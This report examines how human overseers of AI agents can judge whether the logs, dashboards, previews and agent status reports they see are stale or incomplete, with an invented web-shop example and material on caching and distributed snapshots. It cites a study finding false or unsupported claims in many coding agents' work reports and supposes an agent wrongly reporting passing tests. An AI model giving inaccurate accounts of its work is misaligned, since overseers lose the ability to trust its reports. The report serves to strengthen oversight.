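# How human overseers can tell whether what they see of an AI agent's work is current and authentic

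## What an overseer sees when an agent works

An AI agent is software that carries out a task over many steps, with a language model choosing each step. Some agents write and run code, while others fill in web forms, book travel or answer customers. Programmers took them up quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites two surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which found that 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% of a smaller sample did in April 2026.

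An agent's overseer is the person responsible for checking, approving or stopping its work. Overseers rarely look directly at the source state, which is the actual condition of the files, services, accounts and running processes that the agent changes. They usually inspect a view, such as a dashboard, log, preview, summary or approval screen. A view can look normal even when it is out of date, shows a different version from the one about to go live, repeats the agent's own description of its work, or leaves out the part that matters.

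### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. It cannot open a file or run a command, as Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains, so the software around it, called the harness, runs its tools. The harness also stores the model's history and shows its output.

Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes the cycle for the company's coding agent, Codex, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The harness first assembles a text of instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then either produces a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call. One user request can set off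 hundreds of tool calls.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests, which are programs that check whether other code behaves as it should. The agent runs the tests and three fail. It reads two files, edits one of them, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then reports this in a closing message, and the loop ends.

In this example the closing message is true, but the loop would have ended the same way if it were false, because the harness stops whenever the model produces text without a tool call. Anthropic's harness labels such an ending "success" to distinguish it from runs that hit a limit or broke off with an error. A green tick based on that label would show only that the loop ended normally. Bolin notes that an agent's main product is often the code it leaves on the machine, with the message as an addition.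 In its guidance on testing agents, Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### Why people rely on views

An overseer who followed every step would lose much of the time that the agent was meant to save. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when people stop watching, the checking moves into the harness, which has to enforce permissions, keep records and pause the agent at the right moments. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Records of what agents did were clearly visible in 37, but only 6 made clear at which points a person or a rule could stop an action. The audit covers only published material, so it may miss controls that companies do not describe.

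For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. These developers seldom watched an agent while it ran, and they mostly skimmed its log when they looked at it. The form of oversight they discussed most was review after the fact. The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues also suspect that the developers skipped live monitoring because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. That reason doesn't apply to longer tasks, but those also have far more steps to watch.

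*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a framework for supervising coding agents, distinguishes between monitoring the agent during a run, reviewing the result before accepting it, and waiting, when the developer leaves the agent working and turns to something else. A developer who comes back after waiting may see a screen that shows the work as it was an hour ago.

Views also leave things out by design. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), which proposes a graphical interface for overseeing coding agents, draws on Samir Passi's argument that showing all of an agent's activity is infeasible and that which parts are useful depends on the user, task and context. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), a person can best judge a web page by looking at it, whereas a program that processes data may call for a written summary of its main steps, such as how it treats missing values.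 An overseer of a project that includes both kinds of work will therefore have several different kinds of view open at once, and these may disagree.

### A constructed example: the web shop

The following case is constructed. The shop, the agent and every figure about them are invented.

A company sells lamps online. Its payment service, the program that charges customers' cards and sends refunds, can refund only whole orders. The company has asked an agent to add partial refunds, so that a customer who returns one lamp out of three gets the money back for that lamp. An employee oversees the agent through five views.

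| View | What it shows | Where its contents come from |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | The share of card payments that failed, and whether the agent is running | Figures that a monitoring program reads every few minutes |
| Preview page | The refund page as it would look after the change | A test copy of the site, built from the agent's files at one moment |
| Log | The commands the agent ran and their results | The harness's record, by way of a storage service |
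| Status report | What the agent changed and which tests passed | Text that the agent wrote |
| Approval screen | A request to put the new payment service live, with buttons to allow or refuse | The harness, using a command and a description that the model supplied |

The agent's new code has a bug. When a customer uses a discount code, the service refunds the full price of the lamp instead of the lower price the customer paid. One of the shop's 240 payment tests catches this.

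### From the source state to the screen

Information about the bug has to pass through five stages to reach the overseer: a tool result, the harness's record, storage, a summary and a display. It can get lost or distorted at any stage. The harness behaviour described below is real, and most of it comes from the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and for the kit for building other agents on it.

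The agent runs the tests, one fails, and the output is 20,000 characters long. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, when a failed command produces more than roughly 10,000 characters, the model receives only an excerpt from the beginning and the end. The agent therefore sees the count of "1 failed" on the last line, but not the name of the failing test or the wrong amount, which are in the middle. When the agent fetches a web page, Claude Code's tool usually gives the page and a question to a smaller model and returns that model's answer, a process Anthropic calls "lossy by design". If the shop's agent looks up the card company's refund rules this way and the answer doesn't mention discounts, the rules may still cover them. The tool also keeps each response for 15 minutes by default, so an agent that fetches the page again within that time may get an outdated version. Even a complete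 tool result describes its source only at the time of reading, so a later edit can make it false.

The harness then adds the result to its record, but that record is often incomplete. An agent can hand part of the job to a subagent, a second agent with its own history, and only the subagent's final text comes back into the main conversation. If a subagent ran the payment tests, the main record holds its one-paragraph answer and none of the test output. Claude Code moves most unfinished commands into the background after two minutes, unless the model has set another limit, and records a notice and the location of a file. If the command later fails, the failure appears in that file. An overseer may also not see what a command changed. Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code that a reviewer reads.

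Companies that run many agents often copy the records to a central store, and the shop's log screen reads from such a store. Anthropic's session storage documentation describes these copies as best-effort. The harness tries to deliver each batch of entries at most three times. If delivery fails, it issues an error message, drops the batch and lets the agent carry on. If the dropped batch contained the test run, the overseer sees a log that goes straight from one edit to the next. A full copy usually remains on the machine where the agent ran. But if the agent had resumed an earlier session from the central store, the harness deletes the local copy at the end, and the dropped entries are permanently lost.

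Summaries further shorten the record an overseer sees. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so harnesses replace the older part of a long conversation with a condensed version, a process called compaction. In an example from Anthropic, one of the two functions for reading a session returns 18 messages, while the other returns all 503 stored entries. A log screen built on the first function would look complete despite showing only those 18 messages. Codex also compacts its history, and Bolin mentions that the shortened version includes an encrypted item that the model uses but an overseer cannot read. The agent's status report is a summary too, and it is harder to rely on because the agent is describing its own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435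 such reports. The agent working on the lamp shop might report that "partial refunds work and the tests pass" after compaction had removed the failure from its history.

The display can still omit a fact that gets this far. Early in 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, complained in *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat* that the screen no longer showed which files the agent had read. The reply confirmed that only the word "Read" remained once a read had finished. Claude Code limits the number of web searches in a session. When the model reaches the limit, it gets a notice that the user does not see, and on the screen the blocked search looks like one that "did nothing". Some omissions are deliberate. Anthropic turned off summaries of the model's reasoning by default in interactive sessions, according to one of its release notes. The lamp shop's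 log screen might collapse the whole test run into one line, "Ran tests", and show the failure only after a click.

In each of these cases the overseer sees much the same screen, and the refund bug isn't on it, but the remedies have little in common. A longer excerpt would have helped at the first stage but would not fix a dropped batch.

### What to ask of any view

For the lamp shop's overseer, as for any other, a view raises five questions.

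The dashboard's figure for failed payments may be four minutes old or, if the monitoring program has crashed, four hours old. What an overseer sees is often old because it comes from a cache, a store of copies that a system keeps so that it does not have to fetch or compute the same thing again. A cache saves time, but the original can change while the copy stays the same.

If the agent edited the refund code after someone built the preview page, the overseer is seeing the earlier version. The overseer can check for this by comparing digests. A digest is a short fingerprint that a cryptographic hash function computes from data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different fingerprint. If the previewed code and the code about to go live have the same digest, they are for all practical purposes the same code.

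The harness records the log, and the agent writes the status report. When both contain the sentence "all tests pass", the log entry is independent evidence only if it came from the test program, not if it is a stored copy of the agent's message.

Every view of an agent's work omits something, so the overseer needs to know whether the omitted part bears on the decision and whether the screen marks where something is missing. When a file is too long, Claude Code's file reader gives the model the first part, with a notice of how much of the file it has received. When a batch of entries is dropped from the central store, the log itself doesn't mark the gap.

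A decision based on what the overseer sees may no longer fit the situation when the agent acts on it. For example, the overseer may approve a release at noon, and the agent may carry it out after a colleague has changed the same service.

Answering one of these questions does little to answer another. For example, the preview can be seconds old but built from the wrong files, and a fully authentic log can describe yesterday's work.

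### Wrong views and misread views

A view is wrong when it does not match the source state, or when it omits something the decision depends on and gives no sign of the omission. A misread view is accurate, but the overseer misunderstands it, skims it or never opens it. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether an attentive expert with unlimited time would also form a false belief from the same screen. If so, the view is wrong. Some cases are borderline, such as the failure collapsed under "Ran tests", which the expert would find but a tired employee would miss.

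Overseers commonly misread what they see. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated an agent's plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done, even though the plan may have been displayed correctly. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and 61% of those who carefully read most or all of an agent's code also said they often let through some kind of action, such as running a command, with little scrutiny. The figure is self-reported and the sample was not representative, but it shows that care with one view need not carry over to the next. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that long use of automated systems wears down the skills that oversight requires.

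Those are problems of attention, training and interface design. The rest of this report is about wrong views, which need technical remedies because reading them more closely does not help. The employee at the lamp shop could study a four-hour-old dashboard all afternoon without learning how the payment service is doing now.

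## How old a view is and whether it is still true

A view's age is the time since a program or a person read its information from the source state. The view is stale if it no longer matches that source state. Copies tend to go stale as they get older, but age alone doesn't determine whether a view is stale. Suppose the lamp shop's overseer opens a copy of the refund policy that the harness made three weeks ago. If nobody has edited the policy since, the copy is still true. If the overseer then opens a list of running commands that the harness read one second ago, while the agent is starting and finishing several commands a second, the list is probably already false.

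A view's age is much easier to establish than whether it is stale. If the view carries the time of its last reading, the overseer can subtract that from the current time. To find out whether the view is stale, somebody has to look at the source again, and whoever does that no longer needs the copy. *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness* (Cho and Garcia-Molina, 2000) addresses this problem for stored copies of web pages by estimating staleness from how often the originals changed. The paper uses "age" differently. A copy has age zero for as long as it matches the source, and the count starts when the source changes. By that definition, the three-week-old refund policy has age zero. Below, "lag" refers to the paper's quantity and "age" to the time since the last reading.

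### Refresh period and delay

Engineers who study status displays use a measure called the age of information, which is the current time minus the time when the newest update received was generated. The age therefore includes the time the update took to arrive. If the monitoring program reads the shop's payment failures at 12:00:00 and the figure reaches the dashboard at 12:00:10, the figure is ten seconds old when it first appears. An "updated just now" label would hide that delay.

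If a display refreshes every T seconds and each figure appears D seconds after it was read, the figures on display are D + T/2 seconds old on average. Each figure is D seconds old when it appears and D + T seconds old when the next one replaces it. Because its age grows steadily, the average is halfway between the two. If the shop's dashboard refreshes every four minutes with a delay of ten seconds, its figures are between 10 and 250 seconds old, and 130 seconds old on average.

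The formula also shows which improvements would help most. Refreshing this dashboard every two minutes would reduce the average age by a minute, while removing the delay would reduce it by only ten seconds. For a log screen that refreshes every two seconds but receives its entries through a storage service that takes 30 seconds, the average age is 31 seconds, and doubling the refresh rate would reduce it by only half a second. The formula assumes that the refreshes keep arriving.

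### When more frequent updates make a view older

According to D + T/2, a shorter refresh period always makes a view more current if the delay stays the same. But when updates have to queue, sending more of them can make a view older, as Sanjit Kaul, Roy Yates and Marco Gruteser showed in *Real-Time Status: How Often Should One Update?* (2012).

In their basic model, a source sends updates at random moments to a single processor, which handles them in order of arrival and takes a randomly varying time over each. The processor can handle μ updates per second on average. The load, ρ, is the rate at which updates arrive divided by μ, so a load of 0.9 means that the processor is busy 90% of the time. The average age of the view is then

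average age = (1/μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ)).

The 1 stands for processing time. The term 1/ρ is large when the source sends updates rarely, and the last term is large when updates pile up in the queue. The sum is smallest at a load of about 0.53, when the processor is idle nearly half the time.

Suppose each update takes one second to process on average. If the source sends one every ten seconds, the view is 11 seconds old on average. The average age is lowest, at 3.5 seconds, when the source sends an update roughly every 1.9 seconds. If it sends nine updates every ten seconds, the average age rises again to about 10 seconds, because each update waits behind older ones and is out of date by the time it reaches the screen. Using the processor fully is therefore close to the worst setting for the overseer.

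The result depends on updates arriving at irregular intervals or taking different amounts of time to process. If both were constant, no queue would form until the processor reached full capacity. The result also depends on the processor handling updates in order. If each new update instead replaces any older one, even one already being processed, the last term disappears and sending updates more often only helps. This works for a dashboard that shows a single current figure, because nobody needs the older readings. A log has to keep every entry, because each records a different event, so a log screen is likely to fall behind when an agent is busiest. The survey *Age of Information* (2020) covers many later variants of the model, including updates with deadlines and several sources that share a queue.

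### How likely a view is to be stale

The chance that a reading is stale depends on its age and on how often the source changes. The simplest assumption is that changes follow a Poisson process, meaning they occur independently of one another at a fixed average rate λ. The probability that the source has changed at least once since a reading of age a is then 1 − e^(−λa).

If a source changes every 20 seconds on average (λ = 1/20 per second), a view of it that is five seconds old has a 22% chance of being stale. The chance rises to 63% at 20 seconds and 95% at 60 seconds.

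An overseer may look at a display at any point between two refreshes, so the average over the whole period is more useful. Cho and Garcia-Molina derive the share of time for which a regularly refreshed copy is up to date. With no delay, it is (1 − e^(−r))/r, where r is the average number of changes between two refreshes (λ multiplied by the refresh period). For the source that changes every 20 seconds, a display refreshed every 60 seconds has an r of 3 and is stale about 68% of the time. Refreshing every 5 seconds reduces r to 0.25 and the stale share to about 12%. If each of those refreshes also takes 5 seconds to reach the screen, the stale share rises to 31%.

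A copy refreshed as often as its source changes is still out of date 37% of the time, because some changes come soon after a refresh and are not copied until the next one. Cho and Garcia-Molina calculate that keeping a copy up to date 80% of the time requires refreshing it about twice as often as the source changes.

They also found that maximizing an average of this kind can mean neglecting the items that change fastest. In one of their examples, five items change once, twice, three, four and five times a day, and the system can make five refreshes a day in total. To keep as many items as possible up to date, it should never refresh the item that changes five times a day, because each refresh would keep that item current only briefly. To minimize the average lag, it should refresh all five items about once a day, and the fastest one slightly more often than the rest. An overseer's screen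 on which 80% of the panels are correct may therefore be designed never to refresh the panel that shows what the agent is doing.

### Why agents do not fit the random model

Cho and Garcia-Molina had some evidence for their assumption that web pages change at random. They visited about 720,000 pages every day for four months in 1999. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the pattern that random changes would produce. But daily visits could not show whether pages that changed several times a day followed the same pattern, and Cho and Garcia-Molina acknowledged that some pages may change on a fixed timetable.

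Agents work in bursts. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, supplied by 43 developers. The median user request led to 2 tool calls, while one request in a hundred led to 113 or more. Calls lasted from milliseconds to hours, and those longer than a minute made up 4% of the total but 85% of the time spent on tools. Long pauses often followed a finished request, while the developer read, thought and typed. *AgentLens* (2026), which traces several agent frameworks, likewise describes their rhythm as "request-paced and bursty". Neither paper gives a rate of change for the formula, since many tool calls only read files and change nothing.

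The formula can be far off when changes come in bursts. Suppose an agent edits a file every two seconds for one minute, then runs tests for nine minutes without changing it. That is 30 changes in ten minutes, or one every 20 seconds on average, as before. A display of the file that refreshes every 60 seconds is wrong during nearly all of the editing and until the first refresh afterwards, or roughly 15% of the ten minutes. The formula gives 68%, which is far too high for the ten minutes as a whole and too low for the minute of editing.

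Many overseers look at the screen when the agent reports that it has finished, which is often just after its last changes. A slow display is more likely to be stale at that moment than it is on average.

The formula also treats a view as stale from any change until the next refresh, even though a later change can reverse the first. If a test passes, fails and passes again between two refreshes, "passed" is correct at both refreshes, but the overseer can't see the failure, which may point to an intermittent fault. To catch it, the overseer needs a history of the test results.

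### ChurnBench

In *ChurnBench*, Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) measured how often an agent gave wrong answers because its data had gone stale. They simulated a company that manages software licences, where employees join and leave, licences are reassigned and suppliers change their prices. The simulator recorded all 56,370 events in a ledger. An agent then answered 180 questions about the company, such as which cost centre spent the most, and drew much of its information from a store of copied data.

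Because the ledger shows the state of the company at any moment, the researchers could work out the right answer to each question both for when it was asked and for when the store had last read the data. If the agent's answer was wrong when the question was asked but right at the last reading, they counted a freshness error. If it was wrong at both times, they counted a reasoning error. For example, if a software bill was $9,000 when the store last read the prices and is $9,400 now, an answer of $9,000 is a freshness error and an answer of $7,000 is a reasoning error. If an answer drew on several pieces of data, they used the oldest reading. The distinction matters because a better refresh schedule can fix freshness errors but not reasoning errors.

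The researchers expected errors to increase with cache age, the time since the store was first built. They tested stores built 1, 14 and 28 days before the questions and found 7, 4 and 4 freshness errors. The store refreshed its contents on a schedule, so most of the copies in a 28-day-old store were only a few days old. When they turned the schedule off, freshness errors at 28 days rose from 4 to 45, and the share of correct answers fell from 65% to 37%. At one day, turning it off made no difference, and the same seven questions went wrong.

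The errors at 28 days came from different kinds of data:

| Data | Scheduled refresh | Age of the copy with the schedule on | Freshness errors with the schedule on | Freshness errors with it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a user is active | Every day | 1 day | 0 | 15 |
| Who holds which licence | Every day | 1 day | 0 | 10 |
| Prices | Every 7 days | 5 days | 4 | 20 |
| Contract terms | Every 30 days | 29 days | 0 | 0 |

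With the schedule off, all the copies were 29 days old. The contract terms caused no errors at that age in either setting, because contracts rarely changed. The whole ledger contains only 27 renewals. Singh and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the refresh period multiplied by the rate of change. This product is the same as Cho and Garcia-Molina's r, although Singh and colleagues simulated a very different system.

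ChurnBench also reports a misleading metric. The system counted how often the agent had used a copy past its refresh date, and the count was zero whether the refresh schedule was on or off. This was because the store renewed every copy in time when the schedule was on, and the program skipped the check when it was off. An overseer watching that count would have seen no difference between 4 errors and 45. The time of the last refresh for each kind of data would have shown the difference at once.

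All of these figures come from one model, one agent framework and one simulated business. Error counts of 4 and 7 are too small to rank the three store ages, and only the 14-day run used the model's reasoning mode. The increase from 4 to 45 is much more reliable, since only the refresh setting differed between those runs. The simulated company also did not change while the agent answered, so the experiment doesn't cover changes that occur within seconds, which matter most to someone watching an agent live. The experiment is good evidence for how the mechanism works, but it doesn't show how often agents in real companies answer from stale data.

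### Dashboards that combine several agents

On a dashboard that covers several agents, the information about each agent may have a different age. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed format for agents to report their state, includes a sample dashboard for twelve agents. Each row gives the time since the agent's last heartbeat, a signal that an agent sends regularly while it is running. If the system cannot reach an agent, the dashboard marks that agent's last known task as stale. This label warns that the task may have changed, but the dashboard cannot confirm whether it has. Even if every row is recent, the rows may not be consistent with each other.

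Suppose the lamp shop now runs two agents, a testing agent that looks for bugs and a coding agent that fixes them. Each has a panel that shows how many unresolved failures are on its list. The only unresolved failure is the refund bug. At 12:00:01 the testing agent takes it off its own list and sends it to the coding agent, which receives it and adds it to its list at 12:00:02.

If the dashboard reads the testing agent's list at 12:00:00 and the coding agent's at 12:00:03, each panel shows one failure, for a total of two. If it reads the coding agent's list at 12:00:00 and the testing agent's at 12:00:03, both panels show zero. Each panel was correct when the dashboard read it and is no more than a few seconds old, but both totals are wrong because there was exactly one failure throughout. The total of zero is more dangerous, because an overseer who sees two failures would look for a second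 bug, while one who sees zero has no reason to look.

Reading both lists at the same instant would not always help. Halfway between 12:00:01 and 12:00:02, the failure is on neither list, because it is in a message on its way from one agent to the other.

### Putting events in order without a shared clock

To decide which readings fit together, an overseer needs to know the order of events. Timestamps can give the wrong order because each computer has its own clock. If the coding agent's clock runs two seconds slow, a combined log will show the failure arriving before the testing agent sent it. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) puts the error of a typical quartz clock at up to about one part in a million, or nearly a tenth of a second per day. It shows that timestamps order events reliably only if the clocks differ by less than the time the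 fastest message takes.

Lamport's alternative orders events without using clock time. He defines a relation called "happened before" by three rules. If two events occur in the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one. The sending of a message happened before its receipt. And if a happened before b, and b before c, then a happened before c. If neither of two events happened before the other, they are concurrent, so neither can have influenced the other. Because concurrent events are left unordered, the order is called partial.

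In the lamp shop, the testing agent removed the failure before the coding agent added it. The dashboard reached a total of two by combining the state after the addition with a state from before the removal. That combination is impossible because it includes an effect without its cause. The total of zero came from a possible combination, since a sent message may still be on its way, but the dashboard didn't count that message.

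Programs can track the order of events with counters. In Lamport's scheme, each process increases its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message, and the receiver moves its own counter past that value. An event that happened before another then always has the lower number. But a lower number in a log does not prove that one agent knew what another had done, because concurrent events can also get different numbers. A vector clock keeps a separate count for every process, which makes it possible to tell whether one event happened before another or the two were concurrent.

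*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) applies vector clocks to teams of agents. In one example, an agent tests a piece of code, another checks its security, and a third decides whether to merge it into the main version. The third agent may merge only if the latest results that have reached it are favourable and concern the same version of the code. If the tests pass and a later test fails, but the message about the failure is still in transit when the agent decides, the rule allows the merge. An overseer who later reads a log sorted by sending time will see the failure listed before the merge and may conclude that the agent ignored it. Vector clocks let the overseer see that the agent could not have known about the failure. The merge may still have been a mistake, because the rule guarantees only that the decision fits the information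 that had arrived.

No such scheme can account for messages sent outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then phones a friend, who enters another request on a different computer. The system may put the friend's request first. Overseers often communicate this way too. When an employee sees a failure on the screen and calls a colleague to halt a release, no agent's log contains the order of those events.

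### Taking a consistent snapshot

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) compares recording a whole system to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The sky is too wide for one photograph, the photographers cannot all take their pictures at the same instant, and the birds keep moving. The paper's method produces a set of recordings that fit together, without stopping the system.

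The algorithm uses a special message, called a marker, that has no effect on the work itself. Any process can start by recording its own state and then sending a marker to every process it sends messages to, before sending them anything else. A process that receives a marker and has not yet recorded its state does so at once, records the channel the marker came through as empty, and sends out markers of its own. If it has already recorded its state, it records the channel as containing the messages that came through it after the process recorded its own state and before the marker arrived.

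Suppose the coding agent starts a snapshot just before 12:00:01. It records zero failures and sends a marker to the testing agent. Before the marker arrives, the testing agent takes the refund bug off its list and sends it to the coding agent. The testing agent then receives the marker, records zero failures and sends a marker back. Messages arrive in the order they were sent, so the coding agent receives the bug before the marker. It has already recorded its own state, so it records the bug as a message in transit. The snapshot shows zero failures on each list and one in transit, for a total of one. If the testing agent had started the snapshot instead, it would have recorded one failure and sent its marker before the bug. The coding agent would then have recorded zero, again for a total of one.

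The snapshot may still show a state that never occurred at any single moment. Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have passed through that state, because it is reachable from the state in which the snapshot began, and the state in which the snapshot ended is reachable from it. This makes snapshots reliable for what they call stable properties, which stay true once they become true, such as "this run has ended" or "these two agents are each waiting for the other" (as long as nobody intervenes). If a snapshot shows a stable property, the property still holds when the snapshot is complete. If the snapshot doesn't show it, the overseer learns only that the property did not hold when the snapshot began. "No test is failing" isn't stable, because a test may fail a moment later, so an overseer who sees it in a snapshot can't assume it is still true.

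The method also requires messages to arrive in order and without loss, and every process to follow the marker rules. Agents often pass work to each other by editing shared files or records in an outside service, which don't carry markers. If the testing agent reported the refund bug in a shared file, a snapshot of the two agents' lists and messages could miss the bug unless the snapshot also included the file.

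## Keeping a view current through expiry, revalidation and invalidation

Most of what an overseer sees is a stored copy, and there are three ways to limit how long a copy can stay wrong. Expiry gives each copy a lifetime, after which software should check it before relying on it. Revalidation is that check, a request to the source to find out whether the copy still matches. With invalidation, the source sends a message that cancels copies when its data changes. The refresh schedule in ChurnBench was a form of expiry.

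*HTTP Caching*, by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, is the internet standard for how browsers and other caches store and reuse web pages. It defines expiry, revalidation and invalidation precisely enough to show what each method can and can't do for an overseer.

### Lifetimes

A web server can attach a lifetime in seconds to each page it sends. A cache may reuse its copy without contacting the server while the copy is younger than that lifetime. The standard calls a copy "stale" once its lifetime is over, even if the original hasn't changed. "Expired" is a clearer word, because the copy may still be accurate.

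As on a dashboard, the age includes time in transit. Suppose the lamp shop's preview page has been in a company-wide cache for 20 seconds, takes 2 seconds to fetch, and sits in the overseer's browser for 30 seconds. Its age is then 52 seconds. The browser can calculate this without comparing clocks, because the company cache sends the 20-second figure with the page.

If the server sets no lifetime, the cache may estimate one. A typical setting is 10% of the time since the page last changed, so a copy of a refund policy that nobody has edited for 100 days could be reused for 10 days. This works badly when an agent starts editing a page after months without changes, because those months give the old copy a long lifetime.

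A cache that can't reach the server may normally keep using an expired copy. A server can forbid this with the "must-revalidate" instruction, which makes the cache return an error instead. The standard reserves this instruction for pages where reusing an old copy could cause real faults, such as a financial transaction that silently fails to go through. The shop's dashboard of failed payments is a good candidate, because an error message would at least show the overseer that something is wrong.

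### Checking a version tag

Suppose the shop's test server sends the refund preview with a lifetime of 60 seconds and a version tag, "v7". The overseer opens the page at 12:00:00, and the browser stores it. At 12:00:20 the agent changes the page and rebuilds the test copy, which now has the tag "v8". When the overseer opens the page again at 12:00:40, the browser shows the old version without contacting the server, as the standard allows.

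At 12:01:30 the overseer opens the page a third time. The stored copy has expired, so the browser sends a conditional request. These are its main lines:

```
GET /refund-preview HTTP/1.1
If-None-Match: "v7"
```

The server compares "v7" with the current tag. They differ, so it sends the new page:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
ETag: "v8"
Cache-Control: max-age=60

(the new page)
```

If the agent had changed nothing, the server would have replied "304 Not Modified", and the browser would have reused its copy and reset its age to zero. A 304 reply contains no page, as http.dev's *HTTP Conditional Requests* shows, so checking an unchanged page transfers little data. The shop could have avoided the error at 12:00:40 by marking the page "no-cache". Despite its name, this instruction lets a browser store the page but requires it to check with the server before every use.

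The check can miss a change if the tag stays the same when the content changes. Fielding and Reschke (2014), in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, an earlier edition of the rules, distinguish strong tags, which change whenever the content does, from weak ones, which may not. For example, a weather report that changes every second might keep the same weak tag for a while so that caches can reuse it. A modification time in whole seconds can also be weak. If a file changes twice within one second and a browser fetches it in between, the browser's outdated copy has the same time as the new file and passes the check. An agent's script can easily save a file twice in a second, though people rarely do. Using a digest of the content as the tag avoids this problem.

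A 304 reply may also come from a cache between the browser and the server. The standard allows such a cache to compare the tag with its own stored copy, which may be out of date. Even a reply from the test server only confirms that the browser's page matches the test copy, which may be older than the agent's files.

These rules govern what a cache does with a request. Fielding and colleagues note that the rules cannot force a browser to refresh its display, so an overseer who leaves the preview open in a tab all afternoon may be looking at a page that expired one minute after it loaded.

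### Why cancelling copies is hard

Invalidation can correct a copy sooner than the other methods because it doesn't wait for the copy's lifetime to end. But it works only if a message reaches every copy. On the web, when a request that could change a page succeeds, each cache that the request passed through must delete its copy or mark it to be checked before reuse. Fielding and colleagues warn that caches elsewhere keep theirs. If the agent uploads a new refund page, the upload doesn't invalidate the copy in the overseer's browser, because it never went through that browser.

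Copies in other forms are harder to find. The shop's refund rule may also appear in a screenshot, a subagent's summary and the agent's status report. To cancel these copies, a system would need a record that each came from the refund rule.

*Scaling Memcache at Facebook* (Nishtala, Fugal and colleagues, 2013) describes how Facebook removed outdated items from its caches. Every command that changed the database also listed the cached items it affected. A program on each database server read the log of completed changes and sent deletions to every group of caches in the region. If some deletions got lost, the program could send them again from the log. Only 4% of the deletions removed anything, since most went to caches that didn't hold the item. Facebook accepted the wasted messages so that it didn't have to track where each copy was. The method still depends on each command listing every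 item it affects, because any item left off the list stays in the cache.

### The refill race

A cancellation can fail even if it arrives on time. Suppose the lamp shop's dashboard reads the number of failing payment tests through a cache that currently has no copy of it.

| Time | Event | Database | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00.0 | The dashboard requests the number, and the cache passes the request to the database | 0 | empty |
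| 12:00:00.1 | The database reads 0 and sends it, but the network delays the reply | 0 | empty |
| 12:00:00.2 | A test run finishes and records one failure | 1 | empty |
| 12:00:00.3 | The cancellation reaches the cache, which has nothing to delete | 1 | empty |
| 12:00:00.4 | The delayed reply arrives, and the cache stores it | 1 | 0 |

The dashboard now shows no failures, and will keep showing none until the number changes again, the copy expires or the cache drops it to save space. This happens even though every component worked and every message arrived. Meta (2022) describes the same race with a value that changes from 42 to 43. In that version, the cancellation carries the new value, and the late reply overwrites 43 with 42.

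A system that invalidates the cached copy before changing the database can still show old data, because another request can refill the cache with the old value before the change goes through. Dropbox's *Meet Chrono our scalable consistent metadata caching solution* (2024) warns of problems with this order and with the reverse, where a server that crashes between the two steps leaves the old copy in place.

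One remedy is to number the versions and never let an older one overwrite a newer one. This fails if the cache runs out of space and deletes the newer entry before the old reply arrives, because the cache then has no version number to compare and accepts the old value.

Facebook addressed this with a token, which the cache issues when a program requests an item that the cache doesn't have. The program must return the token with the value it fetches from the database, and a cancellation voids the token. In the lamp shop, the cache would issue a token at 12:00:00.0, the cancellation would void it at 12:00:00.3, and the cache would then refuse the late reply. The next request would fetch the correct number. Nishtala and colleagues also kept recently deleted values for a short time, so that a program could either wait for the new value or use the old one, labelled as stale. A dashboard could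 show that label to the overseer.

Uber combines expiry with invalidation. A program follows the database's log and updates or invalidates cached entries, usually within a second of a change. It replaces an invalidated entry with a marker rather than deleting it. Uber found expiry alone too slow, but still uses it to limit how long an outdated copy stays in the cache if invalidation fails.

### A fault in production

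Version numbers can also make an outdated value look current. Meta found a cache entry with the value 0 and the label "version 4", while the database had the value 1 and the same label.

The cache had fetched the value and its version number in separate steps. After it fetched the old value, a change updated both in the database, and the cache then fetched the new version number. It now held the old value marked with the new version. The cancellation that followed should have corrected this, but the cache had a brief error while processing it. The code for handling such errors deleted an entry only if its version was older than the one in the cancellation. Since both were version 4, the old value stayed in the cache.

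Meta discovered the fault through a monitoring service called Polaris, which receives the same cancellation messages as the caches. After each message, Polaris requests the item from every copy of the cache, as an ordinary user's program would, and checks whether the answer is up to date. If a copy returns an outdated answer, Polaris checks it again later and raises an alarm only if the mismatch lasts, because engineers soon learn to ignore false alarms. Engineers located this fault in less than 30 minutes with a second tool, which recorded changes to cache entries around the time of each update. Meta writes that such a search used to take weeks.

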